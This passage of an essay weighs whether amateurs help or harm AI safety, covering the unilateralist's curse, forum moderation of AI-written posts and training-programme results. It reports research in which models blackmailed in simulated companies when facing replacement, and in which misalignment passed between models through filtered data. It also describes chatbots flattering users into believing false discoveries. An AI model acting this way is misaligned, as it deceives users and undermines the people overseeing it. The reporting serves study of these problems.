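The formula shows why Leahy's restraint didn't keep the technology private. Suppose six other groups could each have released a copy, and each had a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one would is 74%. A seventh group raises it to 79%, so persuading that group to hold back lowers the chance by only five percentage points.

OpenAI released the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and that survey respondents had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but Solaiman and colleagues found that the people discussing misuse on public forums mostly lacked the skill to do much. They also thought further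 secrecy wouldn't work, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway.

In hindsight GPT-2 wasn't dangerous. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by then anyone could train a model of its class for about $20, and much larger ones were freely available. In the essay Willison was introducing, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision and compared predicting AI risks to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

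The student was right that GPT-2 was safe to release, and the company was too cautious. The episode can't show that amateurs cause harm by acting alone, because releasing the model wasn't harmful. It does show that an amateur may be quite easy to persuade in a few hours, and that this achieves little unless somebody also talks to everyone else who might act alone.

### Fields with a reputation to lose

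One person's mistake can also set back a whole field, even if that person publishes nothing dangerous. 80,000 Hours calls a field "fragile" if this can easily happen. Fragile fields are usually new, and it is hard to tell whether the people in them are succeeding. Outsiders can't judge the work, so they judge the field by the people they associate with it. 80,000 Hours considers global health fairly safe from this because it is large, established and often measurable. It thinks policy and strategy for advanced AI may be the riskiest area it recommends.

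Someone might pitch a new idea to several wealthy donors without thinking through the obvious objections. The donors turn him down, and are then less willing to meet the next person who proposes something similar. Or a promising graduate student might read one poor paper on AI safety, the first she has seen, and decide to study something else. Neither the fundraiser nor the paper's author will learn of the harm they caused.

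First impressions can also be very hard to correct. In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The organisation wasn't confident that this was the best option, but promoting it was an easy way to get publicity. Many people still think earning to give is its main recommendation, even though 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people shouldn't do it.

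80,000 Hours' most striking example, though, is Sam Bankman-Fried, who was not a beginner. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was earning to give. FTX collapsed, prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, and the scandal damaged every cause he had supported. No amateur with a bad paper could have done comparable damage. One amateur's poor work can harm a small field, but the effect shrinks as the field grows, and AI safety now has well over a thousand full-time workers. The field's successes are still hard to measure, so it remains fragile in that way.

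### Advice to beginners

80,000 Hours suggests working in an area for at least one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project, preferably starting at an organisation that can supervise newcomers. Technical subjects may take longer. A beginner who thinks he has found a neglected approach should find out why more experienced people aren't pursuing it, since they may have tried it already. If he can't find training or advisers, he may do better to choose a less delicate problem. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who helped had no time to train first.

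Before starting something risky, a beginner should show the plan to informed people in the field, and drop it if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm. It doesn't matter much if they only think it won't achieve anything. Most people are unenthusiastic about most new projects, and a beginner who needed general enthusiasm would never start. A one-page summary will get more replies than a long proposal. Asking is pointless if he has already decided to go ahead, and he may need a week or two to absorb bad news.

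This is sensible advice, and much milder than telling beginners to stay away. Someone who wants to repeat a published experiment can follow it with little effort, since small projects with no serious downside don't need vetting. Such projects also teach skills. 80,000 Hours also suggests that people with the training and contacts to handle risky projects should take them on and supervise promising newcomers.

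The rule about a significant minority can also stop good projects. Suppose each informed person has a 15% chance of wrongly thinking a worthwhile project harmful, perhaps because they fear it will make AI more powerful. A beginner who asks twenty people and gives up if four or more object will abandon about 35% of such projects. If the chance is only 5%, he will abandon fewer than 2%. So the rule works well where informed people rarely see harm that isn't there, but in AI safety they often disagree about harm.

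### Too much caution

Bostrom and colleagues say the same curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good act. If twenty people can each block it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it bad, somebody blocks it 64% of the time. One of their examples is the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members, though national interest presumably explains many of those.

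To prevent harmful projects, a field may routinely drop any project that a respected person calls dangerous. This gives every respected person a veto, so one person's mistake can block a useful project. A majority vote avoids both errors better than a rule that everyone must agree.

But the majority is sometimes wrong, and then deferring to it keeps people who are right from acting. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including the public might have favored the leak, and that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, because people used to be far too deferential.

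80,000 Hours tells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. After quarrels and misunderstandings, his hospital demoted him, his colleagues stopped washing their hands, and thousands more patients died. 80,000 Hours blames his poor communication. Other doctors were arguably just as much to blame, because they trusted each other's opinions over the falling number of deaths on his ward.

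*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as Bostrom recommends, in which case a conscious rule to conform would make them too timid. Both objections apply most to careful newcomers, who are already hesitant.

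*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict everyone who can act alone, since people who allow for their own fallibility will already be more cautious. This reasoning applies less to somebody who never considers that he might be wrong, so the curse is a better argument against dabblers than against outsiders in general.

### Numbers and power

The formula applies equally to amateurs, professors, companies and governments, and it leaves out how much harm each can do.

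The number of people matters most when an act is easy, can't be undone, and causes harm even if only one person does it. Publishing a method for making AI more capable is an example. Even then, each extra person adds less risk than the one before. If each person has a 5% chance of error, a second person adds 4.75 percentage points to the risk, but the 101st adds only 0.03. If a thousand amateurs can do something harmful, discouraging half of them hardly reduces the risk, so it would be better to make the act harder.

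When few people can act but each can do enormous damage, their power matters more than their number. Suppose a hundred hobbyists and five companies each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging some release, and that further mistakes within a group add no harm after the first. If a bad release does 1 unit of harm when it comes from a hobbyist and 1,000 when it comes from a company, the hobbyists cause about 1 unit of harm on average and the companies about 230.

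Companies may also do harm without misjudging anything. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner gets nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both. A player who expects the rival to deploy anyway faces the same possible disaster whether he goes first or waits, so his choice depends only on the prize, however bad the disaster would be. In this model, both players may therefore rush, even when each expects to lose on balance.

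Talking to peers won't fix that, because the players already agree about the danger. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. The result depends heavily on each side expecting the other to go ahead just as dangerously. Tan cites three economists who modelled the choice before a race begins and found that both sides may hold back if the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

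The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that if governments never agree on a global pause, the leading companies that take alignment seriously could pause together and spend the time on safety research. They could pause only for as long as their lead over the next company that doesn't take alignment seriously, so a two-month lead would give them two months. Hobbyists who hold back don't lengthen that lead.

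A powerful actor can also change how many people can act. While a company keeps a model's weights private, its managers decide what the model may be used for. Once it publishes them, thousands of strangers can each decide for themselves, and the company can't take the weights back.

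## What weak submissions cost the people who sort them

Lost time is easier to count than most of the harms described so far, which are rare or hard to observe. An editor, moderator or mentor has to open each weak paper or post and decide that it isn't worth anyone else's time. This sorting of submissions is called *screening*. LessWrong is the best case to study, because its moderators discuss their workload in public and let anyone see what they reject.

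### Admission to LessWrong

In early April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced stricter rules for LessWrong. Many new users had joined to talk about AI and didn't know the site's standards. Their comments would now stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and they would need a little "karma", the score they get from readers' votes, before they could vote.

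The announcement compares LessWrong to a university, which teaches undergraduates but doesn't admit everybody. One moderator called a first post something like an admissions essay and asked newcomers to make their main point clear in about three sentences. Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many. Some newcomers proposed an AI that does nothing. The moderator compared this to a very expensive rock, because other people would still build AIs that do things. Others described in a sentence what an AI should do but gave no method for getting it to do that. The moderator advised such newcomers to read for about 16 hours, think for another four about one question they couldn't answer, and write up the result.

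According to a draft letter to rejected writers, moderators would ideally discuss each newcomer's work with them, but had too many submissions to do so. They started publishing the rejected posts, usually with a reason for the rejection. *[New] Rejected Content Section* invites readers to look for good posts that the moderators rejected by mistake.

### Discoveries made with chatbots

By late March 2025 the site also had a *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). First-time writers could not submit any AI text. Established users had to vouch for everything they posted and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A 2,000-word post would take at least 40 minutes to check and edit, about five times as long as it takes to read.

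In July 2025 a moderator who posts as Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. The evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had led the model into playing a mind that was waking up. A colleague then produced a table in which the average for the previous month was nearer 8 a day, up from less than 1. This puzzled Raemon, who was used to finding about 30 new users to review each morning and thought the team rejected more than half of them for AI text. The difference was partly because the table left out comments, and moderators had rejected another 80 of those that month. If they were all of the same kind, including them brings the average to about 11 a day, within Raemon's original range. Eight months later Raemon remembered the figure as 15 to 20 a day.

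Chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong. A reader asked several chatbots where to post such material, and every one suggested the site. LessWrong's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many such submissions other places receive.

At Raemon's request, a user wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* to explain to these people what had happened. Training on people's ratings makes chatbots very good at inferring what a person wants to hear. If someone asks leading questions about awakening, the chatbot gives answers to match. With someone who wants to be a serious researcher, it acts like the assistant in a film about a great discovery, and it is enthusiastic whether or not the idea is good. A paper written with its help reads the same whether it is valuable or worthless. According to *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, which appeared that September,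 far more people have fooled themselves this way than have made real breakthroughs.

This makes it even harder for beginners to see that they lack the skill. A cryptographer told the amateur in Schneier's story that his cipher was broken, but a chatbot might have praised it.

### Experiments that don't test anything

By March 2026 the mystical posts had become much rarer, and Raemon was seeing more sophisticated ones. The typical writer had a degree in another subject, admitted to being no expert in machine learning, and had spent months running experiments with ChatGPT. The experiments were in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and often involved "ablation", or switching off part of the model to see what changes. They sounded plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were genuine work.

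Raemon guessed that many of these people really had written and run the code they described. But they judged the result by asking the altered model a few simple questions in English, and the answers didn't mean anything.

A man might, for example, switch off 50 of a model's internal units, ask whether it feels freer, and, when it answers yes, conclude that those units were suppressing its sense of self. But his question is leading, and switching off any other 50 units might have changed the reply just as much. To learn something, he would need to predict which behaviour should change, measure it over hundreds of prompts, and repeat the test with 50 units chosen at random. He would also need a reason to think the result mattered, which these posts usually lack.

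One commenter wondered whether such people could do useful work with guidance. The commenter suggested that some beginners competently repeat what academics did three years ago and need only a summary of later work. Others convert a sentence into a list of numbers, paste the numbers into ChatGPT and ask how it feels about them, and the commenter thought they needed a few computer science courses first. Raemon thought most of the people he saw were sincere but missing "layers and layers of judgment" and would have to start again. They tend to arrive at a bad time to hear this, when they have finished the work and want somewhere to publish it.

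People still write the older kind of post. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, two new users in one week asked for help because Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators.

### Marking what an AI wrote

LessWrong changed its rules on AI writing again in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The moderators conceded that the old policy had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. Writers must now put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a marked block that names the model. They can still use AI for research, code and light editing without marking anything. Software scans posts by both new and established users and automatically rejects any that score above a threshold for unmarked AI text. The moderators also lowered that threshold and warned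 new users that a post made up mostly of marked blocks would probably not be accepted.

The main reason they gave is that readers take a post as evidence of what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it doesn't help to learn that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident at all. Raemon, who wanted a stricter rule, put more weight on a different reason, that people who write something themselves imply that each statement is worth reading.

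Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected to the rule. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it up in his style, and edits the result. As he understood it, the rule would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI text, and he would rather have broken it or published elsewhere than do that. He proposed letting authors state instead that they stood by a piece as if they had written every word. Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, including many with high karma. But Habryka was happy to count tidied dictation as light editing. The detector gave all four posts Nanda had listed a score of zero.

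Another user who worked the same way said he noticed no loss of quality. He later reread his tidied transcripts, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand, though he blamed his own dictation more than the AI. This is only one case, but it is the kind of misjudgement Habryka had in mind, made by someone who wasn't a beginner.

### Labels on the EA Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site, leaves more of the sorting to its readers. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) describes how the first version of its rules, in May 2026, required authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some people disclosed help that didn't matter, while others claimed to have substantially edited low-effort AI posts. So since 3 July, software has scanned every post and labelled those with high enough scores as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The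 moderators also move poor posts off the front page. Self-disclosure failed because conscientious people did too much and careless people too little, and a warning to amateurs might fail in the same way.

Labels didn't satisfy everyone. One daily reader complained of finding 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users, and said that just reading the titles was tiring. This reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but couldn't find the real newcomers among the AI posts. Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, felt increasingly alienated by such complaints. That user often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it.

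### The price of finding a good post

An example with invented numbers shows why moderators skim. A forum receives 200 submissions, two of them worthwhile. Reading each one carefully for an hour takes 200 hours and finds both. Skimming each one for a minute takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes and finds one on average.

| Method | Hours spent | Worthwhile posts found | Hours per find |
|---|---|---|---|
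| Read everything carefully | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Skim everything | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Skim, then read carefully whatever passes, including 1 in 20 of the poor posts | 14 | 1 | 14 |

Skimming takes far less time, but it misses half of the good work. Reading everything would find the second worthwhile post, but it would take about 186 hours more than the combined method. That makes sense only if a worthwhile post is worth more than a month of an expert's full-time work, which may well be true of a few posts but surely isn't true of most.

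If AI then adds 600 poor submissions and no good ones, careful readers will spend 400 hours for each good submission they find, and skimmers about 13, even though the beginners who wrote the original 200 are no worse than before.

The time LessWrong moderators actually spend is close to the figure in the skimming row. Habryka once estimated that the site received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and that moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day rejecting them. That is 25 to 75 seconds per post, or 30 to 90 hours a year. Less obvious cases take longer. Reviewing 30 new users in a morning, at three minutes each, would take a moderator an hour and a half.

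Software now does much of this work. Shortly before the March 2026 rule took effect, a critic searched the public list of rejected posts and found only about 12 that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in the previous six months. The detector had rejected most of the others. The site accepted 507 posts in February alone. The search was quick and may have missed some cases, but if the count is roughly right, AI-written posts were taking up little of LessWrong moderators' time by then.

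Without moderators, readers would have to sort submissions themselves. If 200 people each spend a minute on a poor post before giving up, they lose more than three hours in total. A moderator can save them that time in a minute. When experts refuse to look at submissions, some of the work also moves to other people. One person who had developed an idea with an AI and got no replies from experts decided to write it up for peer review, because referees would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it.

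### Objections to screening out AI text

A rule about who wrote the words is an indirect way to select for good ideas. The critic who counted the rejections argued that producing good automated research should be enough, and that labelling it as AI text forces people to also persuade readers that it is worth their time. The people best at directing AIs that do research may also not be the ones LessWrong already knows. The critic would have let AI posts make up as much as a tenth of the site to find out what they could contribute.

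A moderator replied that the rule restricts only AI prose, not AI research. An outsider who has spent weeks directing an AI through a sound experiment can take an afternoon to describe it in their own words, and will probably understand it better afterwards. This seems right to me in most cases, but the rule is harder on people who write poor English. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* advises them that broken English now puts readers off less than polished AI prose does.

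The same moderator also thought that the models of March 2026 couldn't yet do useful alignment research without an expert checking every result, and that once models could, the big AI companies would probably do that research first. Better models have come out since, and this part of the reply gets weaker as models improve. If an outsider's AI can do sound research, a filter that treats AI prose as a sign of bad work will reject more and more good work.

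Detectors also make mistakes. If one wrongly flagged just 1% of the posts that LessWrong would otherwise accept, it would reject about five good posts a month. Rejected authors can appeal to a moderator, but a newcomer may leave instead. Somebody could estimate the loss by picking a hundred posts at random from the public list of rejections, reading each one carefully and counting how many should have been accepted.

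The objection about feedback is harder to answer. Dabblers are dabblers partly because they get no feedback, so a site that rejects beginners with a form letter helps keep them that way. On the EA Forum, one user argued that people with a bad idea stay stuck on it until somebody explains what is wrong, which wastes their time and deprives society of whatever else they might have done.

But feedback only helps authors who did the thinking themselves. If a chatbot wrote the argument, the author may paste the criticism back into it and return an hour later with a new version, without learning from it. One LessWrong user therefore proposed a separate channel for student work, with a lower standard than the main site, open to people who had already shown some commitment, for instance by getting into a mentored programme. This would direct scarce feedback to people likely to learn from it, but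 would do little for beginners without such connections.

Beginners can also get some criticism from AI. One user asked a model how a working alignment researcher might respond to a draft, greatly improved it, and then decided not to publish it, which saved the moderators some work. Relying on AI criticism is risky for anyone who can't tell good criticism from bad, because a chatbot told to be harsh will find fault with everything.

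### Amateurs or cheap text?

Amateurs were already a burden in 2023, when LessWrong tightened its rules mainly because so many newcomers wanted to discuss AI. But the number of supposed discoveries made with chatbots rose from less than one a day to about eight, with no sign that beginners had become less able. They had acquired a tool that could produce a long, confident post in minutes, along with advice on where to send it.

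Experienced LessWrong users also write with AI, and according to Habryka they too misjudge the results, though less often than new users do. But readers can use an established author's record to guess whether a post is worth opening. With an unknown author, they have only the text. Careful prose used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent time thinking, but because of AI it is now almost no evidence of that, which hurts capable newcomers most.

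The amount of work weak submissions create for moderators depends mainly on how easy it is to submit something, and moderators can change that without telling amateurs to stay away. If LessWrong makes newcomers explain their main point briefly and in their own words, a serious beginner spends an extra hour or two, but someone who wants to post a new chatbot-generated idea every week has to spend that time on each one.

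## What newcomers and outsiders have contributed

People without credentials in AI safety started much of the field. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, is the obvious example. This history seems to count against the last premise of the argument against dabblers, that involving many people does too little good to make up for the harm. Most academics kept away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently they wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how you feel about someone who wants to recruit you to a religion.

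But this history mostly shows who was willing to work on the problem. If established researchers think a subject will embarrass them, outsiders will found it whether or not they are good at it. Some of the founders weren't outsiders. Bostrom was an Oxford academic, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. The self-taught founders' clearest contribution was to insist that the problem mattered when few other people took it seriously, and now that the field is established, nobody needs to do that again. The best figures on what newcomers add now come from the programmes that train them.

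### The training programmes

Three programmes have published enough to compare them. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research with the company's staff for four months. AI Safety Camp, the oldest and cheapest of the three, puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks.

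Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and MATS also welcomes people who have never worked in the field. Getting in is still hard. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 got offers, or 5.7%. A language model screened out the weakest tenth and graded the rest, and mentors then chose from the remaining 804. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%.

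The figures below come from MATS, from Anthropic and from Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). The Anthropic stipend figure is from Rumage's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026).

| Programme | What participants published | What they did next | Cost | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Over 215 publications in four years | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security | $43,200 per fellow for stipend and computing, plus housing and food | MATS |
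| Anthropic Fellows | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published their project | Over 35% joined Anthropic, and others took safety jobs elsewhere | About $125,000 per fellow for stipend and computing | Anthropic |
| AI Safety Camp | 21 of 101 participants published on AI for the first time afterwards, not counting camp projects | 8 of the 101 plausibly changed career because of the camp | About $12,000–30,000 per new researcher | Arb Research, commissioned by the camp |

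The camp's figures look the worst, largely because Arb Research applied a stricter test. It looked up the careers of 101 people from three past camps and found that 21 had published on AI only since attending, of whom eight had no previous research experience in AI or a related field. In a survey of the camp's alumni, four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If none of the others would have said the same, that is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research settled on an estimate of 5–10%. At 1.6%, the same budgets would work out at roughly $37,000 to $187,000 per new researcher.

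Arb Research didn't try to judge whether the new researchers were any good. The other programmes' figures don't show that either, since a trivial paper adds as much to a publication count as an important one. Not everyone agrees that a job at an AI company is a benefit. Someone who thinks Anthropic is speeding up dangerous AI may consider its hiring from the fellowship harmful.

### What the same people would have done anyway

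At least $70 million has gone into programmes that train people for AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without saying which roles it counted.

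A programme that picks the most capable and motivated applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. In a survey of MATS alumni with a 46% response rate, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Those alumni were determined enough that they might well have entered the field without the programme.

Thomas-Walters points out that employers matter too. Suppose 100 alumni get safety jobs, but 60 would have found such jobs without the programme, and 30 of the other 40 took posts that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled. The programme has then added ten people's work to the field, although it can truthfully advertise 100 placements.

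She proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The programmes already hold the scores, and anyone can look up who now works in safety or has published. Applicants only a few points apart should be about equally able, so a difference in their careers eighteen months later would be mostly due to the programme. No single programme has enough borderline applicants for this comparison, so several would have to pool their data, with the applicants' consent or another proper legal basis.

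Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers quickly, including people who would have arrived eventually. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. If transformative AI is only a few years away, as Kidd thinks, gaining half a year is worth funding. But these figures are guesses by people who had just received free housing and mentoring, and a critic with a background in global health told Kidd that participants' opinions are among the weakest kinds of evidence.

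Even the study that Thomas-Walters wants would provide little evidence about dabblers, because it would measure how training affects people near the cut-off, who are already far above the average applicant. More than 2,000 people applied to MATS for that summer and didn't get in. Some of them will carry on alone. The argument is about these people, and nobody has published what becomes of them.

Thomas-Walters's audit shows what an outside specialist can do. She knew a standard method from another field, saw that nobody in this one was using it, and didn't need to understand alignment to point that out. Her post prompted another programme, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application.

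### Two findings by fellows

Anthropic's fellows have produced some research that experienced researchers would be glad to have done. In one project, they studied what they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data.

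The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. The numbers therefore probably carry slight patterns that affect only a model built like the one that produced them, rather than a coded message about owls that any model could learn. The result matters because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. A developer who deletes every objectionable sentence from that output might still pass on an older model's unwanted behavior, and would do better to check where the data came from.

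In the second project, fellows tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model could read sensitive information and send email on its own. The fellows gave it a reason to misbehave, either by arranging for the company to replace it or by giving it a goal that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmail. The scenarios were artificial, so the results don't measure how often a model would do this in a real office, but they do show that the problem wasn't limited to one company's models.

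Fellows' work has also been put to use. One fellow developed a method that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic says it became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Others built AI agents that found flaws in blockchain contracts worth $4.6 million, along with two previously unknown flaws. That project is useful to defenders, but thieves can also learn from it that such attacks can now be profitable, so beginners most need advice before publishing this kind of work.

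All these people had a lot of help. Mentors at Anthropic propose project ideas, and the fellows choose one and develop it with them. For example, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released open-source tools for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer. Anthropic names two of its interpretability researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, as their mentors. Each project also gets about $15,000 of computing a month. The findings are good evidence that carefully chosen newcomers can do valuable work under supervision, but little evidence that the same people would have picked the right question or noticed their own mistakes without that help.

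Apollo Research, the evaluator that tested Claude 4.6, is an older example. MATS fellows co-founded it, and one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, told MATS that Apollo wouldn't exist without the programme, though a founder's statement isn't proof. One such organisation may be worth more than many of the programme's papers.

### The same few bad ideas

People who start without a mentor seem to do much worse. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most newcomers begin with one of a few proposals. He guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People who know less about the subject suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those who like theory tend to reinvent an older scheme in which the AI infers what people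 want from what they do. Wentworth had started with a version of this himself. He thought most newcomers needed about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful.

He was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that one succeeds. That strategy requires funding different ideas. Suppose 200 newcomers each have an idea with a 1% chance of working. If all the ideas are different and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 87%. If the 200 people have only six ideas between them, the chance is about 6%.

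The commenter evhub replied that these ideas aren't bad, but that newcomers offer them as solutions when they are "entire research topics unto themselves". If that is right, the 6% is misleading, because 200 people can each work on a different part of a research topic, whereas 200 people with the same finished plan contribute no more than one.

Later work has supported evhub's view. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes AI agents that devised and tested ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the same task. Eight hours isn't long, and people already understood these failures well. Even so, the idea that Wentworth heard most often from newcomers is now a productive line of research. The newcomers deserve little credit for this, because almost anyone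 can propose that an AI should help, and the contribution was finding out how.

Other commenters worried that experienced people reject ideas too quickly. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out that the field may need someone who can see that a standard objection is wrong, and a beginner whose mentor keeps telling him "that won't work because of Y" may stop questioning Y. Wentworth answered that this is why he gives his students very little feedback on their ideas. He prefers to have them attack each other's plans, and suggests counting how often people change projects as a rough measure of progress. He trained about a dozen people at MATS in 2022 and thought the programme had saved the typical participant about three years. This is his own impression of his course, but the method requires few resources, and a group of beginners can use it without an expert.

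### Betting on a few exceptional people

If a few researchers produce most of the value and nobody can identify them beforehand, a field that admits only the people who look most promising will turn away some of those few. This is the best argument for letting many people in, and it holds even if most of them aren't any good.

Suppose one person in 100 does work worth $20 million, the rest achieve nothing, and training each person costs $100,000.

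| Who gets trained | Chance of including the exceptional person | Cost | Expected value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| The 50 who look best, chosen badly | 70% | $5 million | $14 million | $9 million |
| The 50 who look best, chosen well | 90% | $5 million | $18 million | $13 million |

Training everyone is better than choosing people badly, but choosing them well would be better still. The benefit of training everyone also depends on the people who fail doing little damage. If each of the 99 unsuccessful people did about $100,000 of damage, for example by wasting experts' time, the $10 million gain would be gone.

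There is some evidence that people choose badly among newcomers. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) uses one senior researcher's ratings of 60 people whom the researcher had first met as juniors. The average rating had hardly changed since the first meeting, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people who now ranked highest had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, which could easily have made them seem more or less accurate than they were.

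Chan had reason to doubt early judgements, because the organiser of a 2015 workshop had told him he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety. Beth Barnes added to his post that she had twice come close to losing a job. By then she was running a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Institutions also misjudge finished work. The preprint server arXiv twice rejected a paper by Neel Nanda on how a small network suddenly learns a general rule, and a leading conference later gave an updated version a spotlight. These stories are all about people who succeeded, though, and nobody collects the ones about rejected people who would indeed have failed.

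MATS has tried to measure how well it selects fellows. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, everything in the applications together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. According to MATS (2026), a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards.

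The comparison includes only people MATS admitted, which makes selection look worse than it is. Height is a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, but it still matters in basketball. MATS believes it can at least recognise people who are unlikely to succeed, since mentors almost never pick applicants with low scores. But it never finds out how those applicants would have done. The figures do give reason to doubt fine distinctions among the top applicants, whose ranking MATS itself calls largely guesswork.

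### Too few mentors

An unsuccessful fellow takes up months of a mentor's time, whereas a forum moderator can deal with a weak post in about a minute. Ngo (2023) described alignment as "mentorship-constrained" in *AGI safety career advice*, and mentors are still in short supply. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations with money to hire often lacked senior people to supervise new staff. These organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, which leaves few places where a beginner can learn to work without it.

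MATS would have needed about 1,800 mentors to give all 2,203 applicants the same support as its fellows. The field had over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, most of whom presumably weren't available to mentor. The argument for wide entry therefore works well for applications, which take the applicant a few hours and which software can sort, but poorly for mentoring. MATS partly allows for mistakes in selection by letting people reapply, and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

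Some people propose to avoid the shortage by paying newcomers to think about alignment from scratch for one to four years, with little supervision. They believe the important ideas may be ones nobody has had yet, and that a newcomer who joins an existing team will soon adopt its opinions. Grants for people learning AI safety averaged about $53,000 a year when Arb Research checked, so each attempt would cost roughly $53,000 to $212,000. That isn't absurd compared with the $125,000 Anthropic spends on a fellow in four months. But four years without feedback could turn a newcomer into a dabbler. That risk would be smaller if the newcomers had to defend their ideas to each other and to an occasional expert. A cheaper version is for newcomers to keep an ordinary job, spend five hours a week on the problem, and ask for money only if the work makes progress.

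Senior people from other fields may need less attention. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who works in another discipline, suggested reserving a few places for them at alignment workshops. At worst, the organisers would waste a place for a few days. The commenter admitted to a personal interest, having looked for such an opening without finding one.

### Work that a beginner can check

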